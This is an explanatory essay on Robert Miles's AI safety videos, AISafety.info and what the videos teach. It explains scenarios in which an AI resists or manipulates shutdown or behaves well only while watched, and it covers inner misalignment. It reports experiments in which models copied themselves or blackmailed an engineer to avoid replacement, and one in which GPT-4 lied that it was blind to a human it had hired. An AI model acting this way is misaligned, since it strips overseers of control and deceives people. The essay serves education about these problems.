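# Robert Miles's AI Safety Videos as a First Introduction to the Field

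## Robert Miles, the channel and the advice to start there

Robert Miles is a science communicator who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. He studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and made his first videos for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, before starting his own, Robert Miles AI Safety. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of advanced AI, first persuaded him to take the subject seriously, according to *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, an episode of the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show podcast recorded in November 2023. A group in Cambridge launched a series of AI safety meetups with a talk by Miles and introduced him in its notice, *Engineering Safe AI* on talks.cam, as known from both channels.

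The channel's description, reproduced in the media directory Upcarta, begins "Videos about Artificial Intelligence Safety Research, for everyone." In it, Miles sets science fiction aside and describes the research as "humanity's best attempt to foresee the problems AI might pose" and to find ways of making AI safe and beneficial.

Miles chose YouTube because he thinks videos and tweets shape opinion more than conversation suggests. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), a podcast interview, he argued that people cite the most prestigious source they can get away with, so someone who has watched a video about a book will tell friends what "the book" argues. He said experts neglect these formats because using them loses them some status. Donations from viewers and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, meant he didn't have to chase views.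 But his schedule is irregular, because he wants each video to be the best one on its subject and sometimes abandons one halfway.

Another term that comes up constantly is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. This is hard because developers usually train a system on a proxy, a simple measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system can do well on the proxy while doing something nobody wanted. Oregon State University's *AI Safety*, a lesson from a winter 2026 course, gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 to learn language from the people it talked to. Trolls taught it hate speech, so it met its training objective but was misaligned, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

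AI safety as Oregon State teaches it covers existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as well as bias, privacy, accountability and deliberate misuse. Miles mostly uses the term more narrowly, for the problem of AI more capable than people, so his videos are a poor introduction for a newcomer worried about deepfakes. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site he founded, has a draft scope statement that limits it to dangers on the scale of human extinction from future systems that can outsmart people and act in ways their designers did not intend.

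### How strong the advice is

Guides for beginners often mention Miles, but it is easy to read too much into this. Three claims each need separate evidence: that his videos are a good introduction, that they are the best introduction, and that people should watch them before reading technical papers.

Many people praise the videos. Johnson (2023), in an April post on a personal blog, "highly recommend[s]" one of them, *Intro to AI Safety, Remastered*, to anyone who needs an introduction or wants to educate a friend working on AI. Johnson is more interested in what AI means for the future than in technical details, as is probably much of the audience. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, also recommends starting with the videos. As of July 2025, its *Learn why AI safety matters* described them as "a great place to start" on the fundamentals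 of alignment, but put them last among the eight entries in its list of videos.

These endorsements are less independent than they look. AISafety.info recommends the channel and discloses that Miles founded the site. AISafety.com, a separate site that lists courses, events, jobs and media for people entering the field, recommends him too. But the AISafety.info home page of March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, lists AISafety.com as a partner project. PauseAI also sends its readers to AISafety.com. All of these endorsements come from people who were already worried about AI, and Miles shares that worry. They may well be right about the quality of his teaching, but a sceptic's recommendation would count for more.

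There is much less support for calling the videos the best introduction. The closest is AISafety.com's list of recommended media, *Media channels*, updated on 11 March 2026, which places Miles third overall and first among YouTube channels, just ahead of the animation channel Rational Animations. The two entries above him are discussion forums, the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. AISafety.com does not call the order a ranking, but it looks like a judgement of some kind, because the early entries mix formats and a second batch of YouTube channels comes only after the books. The entry calls the channel the "most popular" in AI safety education, which describes its audience. PauseAI uses the word "best" for a different video, a ten-minute one at the top of its list. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* scores other channels against the average Miles video, a standard chosen "somewhat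 arbitrarily" for use until a better-known or more canonical one is found.

Hardly anyone explicitly recommends watching videos before reading. Even AISafety.info, which Miles founded, begins its undated advice to newcomers with a micro-course of short readings. A playlist of introductory videos comes second, followed by a podcast interview and a book. The Miles channel appears after these, as something to follow on YouTube. The site reserves structured courses for people whose interests have narrowed to, say, alignment research or governance.

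AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* (2025 or later), a long catalogue of other people's introductions, leans further towards text. Its top six recommendations are all written works, with reading times from about ten minutes to about six hours. The longest is a research paper on the unsolved problems of making large language models safe. Miles appears once, near the bottom under "Misc", with a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker. The catalogue links to a separate directory for more video, which may partly explain the emphasis on text, but its readers would not conclude that they should start with Miles.

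Miles doesn't seem to insist that newcomers start with his videos either. The host's summary of a Futurati Podcast episode, *Interview w/ Rob Miles*, lists his suggestions for them as a course called AI Safety Fundamentals, an organisation that supports people who want a career in the field, and a directory of training programmes. Volunteers on his question-and-answer project once invited the public to ask basic questions and suggested first watching a few of his videos or reading one of two popular series of articles, but said none of this was required. His case for YouTube in the 2021 interview also has little to do with what people should watch or read first. If most people who cite a book have only come across a summary of it, then many viewers will watch the video and never read the paper.

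### Course reading lists

The Harvard student group HAIST lists Robert Miles in its *Non-Technical Introduction to AI Safety*, an undated list for people who want the arguments without the mathematics. The entry reads "Robert Miles, an AI Safety YouTuber" and sits beside two blogs under the heading "Blogs, YouTube". It doesn't single out a video or assign any to a particular week, so the videos are optional and the listing is a weaker recommendation than a place in a course schedule would be.

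MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that ran in the spring. The public outline lists the topic of each unit but no individual readings, so it doesn't mention Miles or anyone else. One unit covers inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its training was supposed to instil. Another covers instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. Miles has made videos on both. A teaching assistant could easily show one in a meeting, but this isn't part of the published outline.

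Oregon State's lesson is the most elementary of these, and its text recommends a book on existential risk for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. So organised courses encourage students to start with Miles much less strongly than websites and blogs encourage people who are learning on their own.

### AISafety.info and Stampy

The site Miles founded grew out of a problem with the channel. As he told Clearer Thinking in 2021, people watched the videos, enjoyed them and went on with their lives, because there was no obvious next step. YouTube comments were a poor place for discussion, and he received far more questions there than he could answer well. So he opened a Discord chat server, at first only for his hundred or so financial supporters, and added a bot. The bot, which seems to date from around the end of 2020, is named Stampy after an imaginary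 stamp-collecting AI in one of his Computerphile videos.

The bot, Stampy, searched the YouTube comments for questions and posted one to the server every few hours. Members argued over the answer until somebody wrote a reply and told Stampy to send it. Other members could then mark the reply with a stamp, and once it had enough stamps, Stampy posted it under the video as a semi-official response.

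Stamps did not all count the same. A member's stamps were worth more if other members had stamped that member's own answers, and those earlier stamps again depended on the standing of whoever gave them. Google's original PageRank method rates web pages in the same circular way, by the links they receive from other highly rated pages. The circle is harmless, because it amounts to a set of linear equations that a computer can solve all at once. In a simplified form, if $s_i$ is the score of member $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the stamps that member $j$ has given to $i$, then

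$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j$$

for everyone except Miles, whose score is always 1. That fixed point anchors the rest. Miles was not sure the mathematics needed it, but it was his channel, and he wanted his own idea of a good answer to prevail.

Answers written for YouTube comments are also useful to other people, so the volunteers began collecting them in a public Q&A. Some early readers found a cartoonish stamp collector too frivolous for the subject of human extinction. By May 2023, *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a question thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, referred to Stampy and "his professional-looking face aisafety.info". The site took over the project, and its chatbot is now called Stampy.

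Paid editors joined the volunteers. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, AISafety.info's 2023 funding application, describes five to ten "distillation fellows" working remotely to turn research and argument into short, plain answers. The Long-Term Future Fund had given about $54,000 for this work, and a smaller organisation, Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, about $46,000. After two three-month fellowships, the team announced a soft launch in 2023, with 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft, and planned a full launch for the audience of Miles's channel. The site had drawn 15,000 unique visitors in the 30 days before the announcement, though Steven Kaas, who led the editors, didn't think this was much of a guide to the longer term.

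Early feedback was mixed. One reader, not an expert in AI, tried reading the section for newcomers as if they knew nothing about the subject, and thought it would mean almost nothing to a real beginner because it described systems growing "increasingly capable" without saying capable of what. The team conceded the point. In its application, the team had also described a subtler risk, that an introduction might convince people AI will be enormously powerful without convincing them that alignment is hard, and so lead them to build it faster. That risk applies to the videos as much as to the site.

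No fixed set of articles can cover every question, and this is what the chatbot is for. The prototype was ready to demonstrate in April 2023, when the team presented it in a set of slides, *Alignment Chatbot* (2023). The current version works in stages, which the site sets out in AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*:

1. Stampy looks for a human-written answer on the site and shows it if there is one.
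2. If there is none, it searches a curated collection of articles and blog posts on AI safety. The prototype's developers had cut these texts into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that a computer could find the ones closest in meaning to the question.
3. It passes the best matches to a large language model with an instruction to summarize them.
4. The user sees the summary together with links to the sources.

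Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. AISafety.info admits that Stampy will sometimes make things up, and tells users on its home page to check the sources every time. Beginners are the least likely to do that and the least able to spot an error, so the human-written answers are safer for them.

AISafety.info has been short of money. Its undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, opens with "Stampy is about to die." The team had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 with a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, enough for three or four months, to finish a better chatbot and a video with Miles and to try new formats. The appeal had raised $375 by February 2026, according to AISafety.info's donation page, and $395 by May, enough for about two days of work at the reduced rate.

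Larger donors have given more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of wealthy donors, lists $60,000 for the project in its 2024 round and nothing in 2025. For 2026 it lists two grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They total $162,000, plus $26,000 that the fund marks separately. That would pay for more than a year at the old rate of spending. The gap in 2025 would explain the tone of the appeal, but the appeal is undated, so this is a guess.

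AISafety.info was still active in early 2026. Alignment Research Feed, which collects new writing in the field, includes an article from the site dated 26 February 2026 on a fairly technical point of decision theory. In March, the home page still offered the chatbot and asked visitors to fill in a survey about the project's priorities.

The evidence supports calling Miles the founder, but it is less clear whether he still runs it. He was never its only manager. According to the 2023 application, Miles was responsible for quality control, Kaas was in charge of the editors, a community manager who goes by plex held the project together, and Chris Canal led the developers. The team also hoped to hire a chief executive if it could raise the money. The 2026 home page lists Miles as the founder and "a global team of specialists and volunteers" as the site's maintainers. The appeal mentions making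 more videos "for Rob", wording that would suit a close collaborator.

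## What the videos teach and how they prepare a viewer for papers

Miles's videos build on one another, so it helps to watch them in order. *Intro to AI Safety, Remastered*, from about 2021, gives an 18-minute overview, according to *Robert Miles AI Safety*, a July 2025 listing of videos. After that, it makes sense to go back to an older thought experiment from Computerphile.

### Stamps and strange goals

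The stamp collector, which gave Stampy its name, has an internet connection, an extremely good model of the world and one goal, to get as many stamps as possible. It considers the combinations of data it could send over the internet, predicts how many stamps each would bring in and sends the best one. Ordering a few thousand stamps online would score fairly well, but turning the whole world into stamps would score far better, and nothing in the goal counts against it.

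Some viewers commented that a machine obsessed with stamps is stupid, or that a really intelligent one would work out that killing people is wrong. Miles replied with a video on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal. His argument starts from David Hume's distinction between "is" statements, about how the world is, and "ought" statements, about how it should be. "It is snowing" doesn't imply "you ought to wear a coat" unless you also assume that you ought to stay warm. Miles defines intelligence as skill at answering "is" questions, such as what would happen after a given action, while goals belong with the "oughts". Getting better at prediction therefore gives the stamp collector no reason to stop caring about stamps. It could understand human morality perfectly and use that understanding only to manipulate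 people for stamps.

The argument depends heavily on that definition of intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the practical version of the thesis because accepting it would seem to mean giving up on education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. A stamp collector could exist, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely companies' training methods are to produce one.

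The next idea is instrumental convergence, which covers staying switched on as well as acquiring resources. Someone who wants to visit a distant town will look for a train station, even if they don't care about stations for their own sake. Similarly, the stamp collector would have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't collect stamps once it is off.

A machine with a modest goal can still choose an extreme plan, as Miles explained in his Clearer Thinking interview. Suppose the machine gets credit for each dollar in a bank account up to a million and none for any dollar after that. It can never be quite certain of having the million, so it still tries to maximize the probability. A sensible plan with a 99% chance of success (and nothing otherwise) is worth 990,000 on average. A plan that aims for a billion dollars and has a 99.9% chance of ending up above a million is worth 999,000,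 so the machine picks the second plan, regardless of how it affects everyone else.

### The stop button in numbers

In the Computerphile video *AI "stop button" problem* (3 March 2017), Miles asked how anyone could fit a working off switch to a general AI. In his example, a robot is on its way to make tea, a baby is on the floor in its path, and the robot's owner runs for the stop button.

Say that the tea is worth 100 to the robot and that it expects a 40% chance that the owner will press the button if it does nothing about it. Let $S$ be the value to the robot of shutting down. Leaving the button alone is then worth

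$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times S$$

on average. Blocking the button guarantees the tea, and pressing it guarantees $S$.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button itself | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 0 | Resists |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Has no preference |
| 150 | 120 | 100 | 150 | Shuts itself down |

If the robot gets a reward of 0 when its stop button is pressed, it fights its owner. If the reward is 150, the robot is useless and may also be dangerous. When it can't reach the button itself, it has a reason to frighten or trick its owner into pressing it.

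Instead of fighting, a cleverer robot facing the first row might steer around the baby only while the owner is watching. Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, a summary of the video, calls this "Volkswagen" behaviour, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

The three-way tie in the middle row is easily broken. If making the tea takes 2 points of effort, the tea is worth 98 to the robot and pressing its own button is worth 100, so it turns itself off immediately. In 2010 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a better version, called utility indifference. The robot's reward for being shut down becomes whatever it would have expected to get by carrying on, in this case 98, instead of a fixed 100. The robot then has no reason to press the button or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

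The robot also has no reason to look after the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that a machine might find another use for the button's parts. If the scrap is worth 1 point, taking the button apart gives the robot 99 points instead of 98. The robot might also build a second robot to fetch the milk, and its goal doesn't require the second one to have an off switch. *Human Control* (2023) gives demanding conditions under which indifference does make a machine safe to shut down. The human must stay vigilant and remain able to turn off any helpers the machine has built, and the machine must lose nothing by being cautious.

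Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues drew up for such an AI in 2015. The AI must shut down when someone presses the button, and it must have no incentive to prevent or cause shutdown. A shutdown value of 0 gives it an incentive to prevent shutdown, and a value of 150 gives it an incentive to cause shutdown. The AI must also pass its shutdown behaviour on to whatever it builds, and Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail this requirement.

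Another approach makes the machine unsure of its own goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot knows that its estimate of what the human wants may be wrong. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 100 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Going ahead is worth 20 on average, while letting the owner decide is worth 60 if the owner allows every good plan and stops every bad one. But people make mistakes, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds an irrational human to the model. If the owner is wrong half the time, letting the owner decide is worth only 10, and the robot does better by ignoring the button. Computerphile's follow-up video, *Stop Button Solution?*, raises the same problem. As Summify notes, the AI might override a shutdown command because it believes it knows better than the human.

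A viewer who has followed this far can read the introductions to these papers and see what problem each is trying to solve, but may not be able to follow the proofs. Research is still going on, and in an interview with Wiblin, Max Harms argues that the only safe design for a very capable AI is one that defers entirely to its operators and has no views of its own about how the world ought to be.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

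Miles's series on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, is the best preparation for reading papers because it works through a real one. The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might cause damage that nobody told it to avoid, or find a way to score well without cleaning. Its owners can't check everything it does. It has to try new things without damaging the house and cope with rooms unlike the ones it trained in.

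Miles discussed several of these problems with Clearer Thinking. On unwanted damage, he said that if designers protect the 20 things they care about most, the system may still damage the 21st. He illustrated the problem of unfamiliar conditions with a well-known image-recognition result. A classifier labels a photograph as a panda with about 60% confidence. After researchers add faint, carefully chosen noise that a person can't see, the classifier labels the image a gibbon with 99% confidence.

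### One video beside its paper

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained system itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The paper is more than 35 pages long. Miles covers the subject in a 23-minute video, *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem: Mesa-Optimizers and Inner Alignment*.

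The video keeps the central distinction between inner and outer alignment. Outer alignment means giving the training process an objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment can fail even when that objective is good, because training selects systems only for how well they perform on the training examples, so it can't distinguish between two objectives that agree on all of them.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which every door is red. The designers reward the system for reaching a door:

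$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if it reaches a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

It might instead learn

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if it reaches something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

and get a perfect score. Then someone puts it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. If it learned the second objective, it will navigate skilfully to the wrong thing. This is worse than simple incompetence, because the system keeps its abilities and applies them to a goal that nobody chose.

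Evolution is the other main illustration. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but it produced brains with goals of their own, and people sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

The biggest simplification is in the word "optimizer". A beginner will probably picture an AI that has its own goals, but the paper's definition is narrower. A system counts only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its human designer did the searching. A neural network could likewise act as if it had a goal while only following a large set of learned habits, and its behaviour alone may not show which it is doing. A draft explanation with the same title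 as the video, *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem*, notes that the inner target isn't explicitly represented in current systems. If so, it is unclear whether any current system fits the 2019 definition.

The video also leaves out the mathematics, including a small model of when training would favour an optimizer. Let $P$ be the amount of search that the training process can do, measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of options left. The system will face $N$ different situations, each needing its own strategy. It can do $x$ bits of search for itself in each one, and building a system that can do this uses up $f(x)$ of the training budget. Training has to spread whatever remains over all $N$ situations, while the system can point its own search entirely at the situation in front of it. The best amount of internal search is therefore

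$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

where "arg max" means the value of $x$ that makes the expression largest.

The paper doesn't give numbers, but suppose $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$. With 10 situations, the best $x$ is 0.5 and the benefit over no internal search is negligible. With 100, the best $x$ is 5, which raises the total search per situation from 10 bits to 12.5. With 200, the best $x$ is 10, which uses the entire training budget to build the optimizer and doubles the total from 5 bits to 10. So the more varied the world, the more training favors systems that do their own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

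To follow the paper properly, a viewer still needs to know what a loss function is (the score that training is meant to reduce) and how gradient descent reduces it through many small adjustments. Knowing some reinforcement learning also helps, though a first-time reader can skip the examples of particular systems. The paper has a glossary.

Two sources are useful between the videos and the paper. Hubinger explains the same distinctions on AXRP (2021), a podcast of interviews about AI safety research, and *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) covers the paper in plain prose.

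The paper is worth the effort partly for its caution. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future systems would. But a commenter on *Inner alignment explain like I'm 12 edition* suggested that inner misalignment may be the mechanism missing from the classic arguments for AI risk. The stamp collector example shows that a capable system could have a terrible goal, and the maze example shows one way a system could acquire such a goal by accident.

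### Do viewers learn anything?

Miles argues that videos can convey more of the real content than people expect. He told Clearer Thinking that people overestimate how much an explainer has to simplify. In August 2025 he told the podcaster Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, that the core concepts aren't complicated and that simplifying them never requires saying anything false. He credits long practice for his ability to explain them this way. Much of that practice was answering strangers' questions on Reddit, where he could see which points bored or confused people. Researchers seldom get that kind of feedback from beginners on their papers.

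A video can be accurate and clear and still teach very little. Derek Muller, who makes the science channel Veritasium, found this out during a PhD. In a talk transcribed in *English Transcription Sample*, Muller describes testing students on physics before and after showing them a video. The video directly answered at least 14 of the 26 questions, but the average score rose only from 6 to 6.3. One student remembered the video as saying that a ball in the air was "slowly decreasing in force", which was the student's own mistaken idea.

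In 2008, Muller and colleagues then randomly assigned students to one of four kinds of video on Newton's first and second laws (Mead, 2023, *Saying the wrong thing*). In the most effective video, an actor voiced common misconceptions, which the students then had to reconsider. Students who watched it reported more mental effort and scored higher afterwards. This result wasn't obvious beforehand, because the wrong ideas might only have given students more to keep track of. The experiment was part of a larger programme that involved more than a thousand students over three years (Muller and Sharma, *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations*).

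Several of Miles's best-known videos have the design that worked. The orthogonality video opens with viewers' objections and rebuts them one at a time, and *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety* (16 minutes, from about 2020) goes through a series of arguments that Miles thinks are bad. This is encouraging but indirect evidence. Informed people hold some of the positions that Miles treats as misconceptions, whereas physicists agree about Newton's laws. Nobody seems to have tested Miles's own viewers before and after watching, either. Someone who wants to check their own understanding could pause the stop-button video before each proposed fix and try to predict how it will fail.

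### Are the older videos out of date?

The older videos mostly picture an AI as an agent that maximizes a score, which doesn't look much like ChatGPT. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, told a version of the robot story in another episode of Clearer Thinking, with coffee instead of tea, and called it the "old school answer". In his own interview, Miles also called the utility maximizer a simplification and said that nothing in the real world behaves that way.

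Language models complicate the picture in other ways. They learn from human writing, so they start out with a lot of information about what people want. The draft article *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, which shares its title with the stop-button video, allows that some language models may already be corrigible and says the hard part is making a powerful, goal-directed AI corrigible. Researchers also disagree about whether mesa-optimizers could arise in a network that only learns to predict text. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that this shouldn't be ruled out because there is little or no theory of when mesa-optimizers arise.

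Experiments have since produced behaviour that looks a lot like the old thought experiments. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the World Economic Forum's Radio Davos podcast that AI systems in experiments start to misbehave when they see that a new version will replace them. They might copy themselves to other computers or blackmail the engineer in charge of the change. Anthropic described such a blackmail test in May 2025. Its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers left it little choice but to accept replacement or threaten the engineer, and it often made the threat.

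This is close to the first row of the table, and Computerphile has released a video called *AI Will Try to Cheat & Escape (aka Rob Miles was Right!)*. Miles was right about the behaviour, at least in contrived situations, but the explanation is less certain. Nobody gave Claude a utility function that assigned zero to being shut down. It may have been protecting a goal, or continuing the sort of story in which a cornered machine fights back. The older videos explain the first possibility well but are little help with the second.

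Miles's newer videos deal with language models directly. NeatNit, who posted *AI Ruined My Year* (2024) on a forum, describes it as a review of a year of rapid progress. In one segment, GPT-4 hires a person to solve a test meant to keep out bots and claims to be blind when asked whether it is a robot. In another, it passes a psychological test of whether young children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. A long-time viewer replied that Miles is too keen to describe AI in human terms, and that GPT-4 could have passed by recognizing a puzzle from its training data, even with the names and objects changed. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model understands minds, but it matters less for safety, because a system that can reliably predict what people believe can also deceive them, however it makes those predictions.

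The subject matter has shifted as well. Later videos include *AI Safety Career Advice! (And So Can You!)*, from 2025, and *Using Dangerous AI, But Safely?*. Miles told Shapira that he had become "a little bit more political", with a small p, because what people do now seems to matter more than the technical questions. Those questions still interest him most, but he thinks they may no longer be the most useful thing to talk about. So a newcomer who wants to read alignment papers will still have to go back to the earlier videos, such as those about the stamp collector and the tea-making robot.

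## How many people watch, and what the videos lead them to do

Miles's audience is large for a specialist subject but modest for YouTube. Stormy AI's *YouTube Influencers*, a directory for marketers, lists 167,000 subscribers for the channel and an average of 168,500 views over 30 videos. The listing is undated but was online in January 2026. The directory counts 30 videos for every channel, so the average probably comes from a sample.

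The older figures are lower. Pour put the channel at 145,000 subscribers and its top video at about 600,000 views in *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*, an episode released in March 2024. If both subscriber counts are right, the channel grew by about 15% in roughly two years, which is slow considering how much attention AI got in that time. Miles doesn't publish often, which may explain the slow growth.

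In the autumn of 2025, Miles gave the channel's total watch time as 773,130 hours, or about 46.4 million minutes. A reader's calculation from the same period implies about seven million views, so the average view lasted between six and seven minutes. That is enough time to follow an argument but usually not to finish the video.

Miles estimated that his videos about AI on Computerphile have had 97.3 million viewer-minutes, about twice as many as his own channel. The Computerphile videos also gave his channel its first audience. Miles told Shapira that he mentioned the new channel on Computerphile and had a thousand subscribers before it had a thousand views. Many of his viewers therefore probably came across AI safety on a general computer science channel, without looking for it.

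### What a dollar buys

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out what donors get for their money from AI safety channels. Chen works on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and Abramovitch recommends grants there. Some of the platform's most popular projects have been AI safety videos, so they had a practical reason to ask. Their unit in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM, and they rank channels by QAVMs per dollar:

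$$\frac{\text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m}{\text{cost}}$$

The first three terms give viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wrote a script to collect the view count and length of every video, and he assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each one. When creators sent him their own data, he used that instead.

The other three terms are subjective scores:

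- $Q_a$ is the quality of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world scores 1, and people with more influence, more money or a career decision ahead of them score higher. Abramovitch's extreme case is an audience made up of only the US president, which might score a billion.
- $Q_f$ is fidelity, meaning how well a video gets an important message across. The average Miles video scores 1. If you would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores a quarter.
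- $Q_m$ is how far the message agrees with the evaluator's own values, from −1 to 1. Someone who mainly wants viewers to change careers might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development.

Miles hadn't seen Abramovitch's messages asking for data, so his first result relied on estimates. They were 31.6 million viewer-minutes, a cost of $1 million and a combined quality score of 12, all of it from the audience score:

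$$\frac{31{,}600{,}000 \times 12}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 379 \text{ QAVMs per dollar}$$

Abramovitch and Chen scored good channels at around 150 to 300, so this score was already high. Miles replied that it was far too low. The script had underestimated the viewing on his channel and left out Computerphile, and he could find only about $300,000 in grants. The table shows the effect of each change, with the quality score held at 12.

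| Viewing counted | Viewer-minutes | QAVMs per dollar if the cost is $1 million | QAVMs per dollar if the cost is $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate for the channel | 31.6 million | 379 | 1,264 |
| Miles's own data for the channel | 46.4 million | 557 | 1,856 |
| Channel plus Computerphile, without his earliest videos there | 121.2 million | 1,455 | 4,849 |
| Channel plus all his Computerphile videos about AI | 143.7 million | 1,724 | 5,747 |

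Together, the corrections make the result 15 times the original. Better data for the channel accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and Computerphile and the lower cost for about three each.

The two cost figures measure different things. Abramovitch started with roughly $300,000 in grants over three years, or $100,000 a year, and multiplied that annual figure by the ten years or so that Miles had been making videos. The $1 million therefore includes years of work that no grant paid for. When another creator objected to the same treatment, Abramovitch argued that people can't work unpaid forever and that creators could otherwise improve their scores just by not paying themselves.

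The $300,000 covers only grants, so it leaves out viewer donations and the early years when Miles funded himself. He got the total from an AI research tool and had expected it to be higher. He thinks he first asked for a grant in 2018, for about $40,000. The $300,000 is a reasonable figure for a donor who wants to know what past grants achieved, but comparing it with another channel's full costs would make Miles's videos look cheaper than they were.

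Neither cost figure includes filming and editing the Computerphile videos. The 5,747 in the bottom corner therefore combines the broadest measure of viewing with the narrowest measure of cost, which makes it unsuitable to quote as a finding. Leaving Computerphile out is also hard to defend, because the ten years in the $1 million include the time Miles spent on those videos. With Computerphile's viewers and costs both included, Miles's figure would fall below 557 only if Computerphile had spent more than about $2.1 million on the videos, which seems like a lot for filming someone talking to a camera.

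On these assumptions, the answer is probably between 557 and 1,724. Even that range is uncertain, because the Computerphile total comes from a modified version of the same script. The script undercounted Miles's own channel by about a third, and the Computerphile total could easily be as far off.

Minutes may also be the wrong thing to count. One reader objected that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters much less than the first. Miles tied for seventh out of ten channels on that reader's alternative measure, views per dollar. Abramovitch thinks the drop-off is slight, because people rarely act on a one-minute clip but do sometimes act on long videos and books. Another reader compared counting QAVMs to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents. The figures are also averages over past work, as Abramovitch acknowledged, while a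 donor deciding whether to fund the next video needs to know what the next dollar would do.

Abramovitch estimated that a dollar spent on YouTube promotion buys about eight viewer-minutes. Paying people the world's average income to watch would buy ten. Miles's channel, at the higher cost, produced 46 viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. This is several times better than advertising, even though the advertising figure excludes the cost of making a video. The quality adjustment multiplies the 46 by 12 to reach 557, so the final figure depends on how that multiplier was chosen.

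### The poll behind the score

Abramovitch and Chen disagreed about whether the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counted as an AI safety YouTuber. To settle it, Abramovitch spent three days asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, or who their favourite was. Everyone named Miles first, and nobody mentioned Patel. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. He had not expected this from Miles's view counts, and it led him to rate Miles's audience much higher than those of the other YouTubers.

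The sample was small and far from random. Abramovitch messaged four acquaintances who worked in AI safety. He met the other 46 or so at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday, where he asked anyone who looked friendly. Manifund was considering a fellowship for video creators at Mox, so the people there were not representative of the city. Some of them may well have worked in AI safety too. If none did, and the three people who credited Miles with their careers were part of the poll, those three were among the four he had messaged. Abramovitch accepted that the poll leaned towards San Francisco and towards people interested in AI safety.

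Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View, thought the reasoning was circular. As he understood it, Abramovitch had asked people he already considered valuable, found that they all watched Miles, and concluded that Miles's viewers were valuable. Trazzi was right that this conclusion doesn't follow, though he had an interest in the outcome because Abramovitch had given his channel a quality score of 0.2. If there were 1,000 people of the kind Abramovitch most wants to reach, and all of them subscribed to Miles, they would still make up only 0.6% of Miles's 167,000 subscribers, and the poll contains no information about the other 99.4%.

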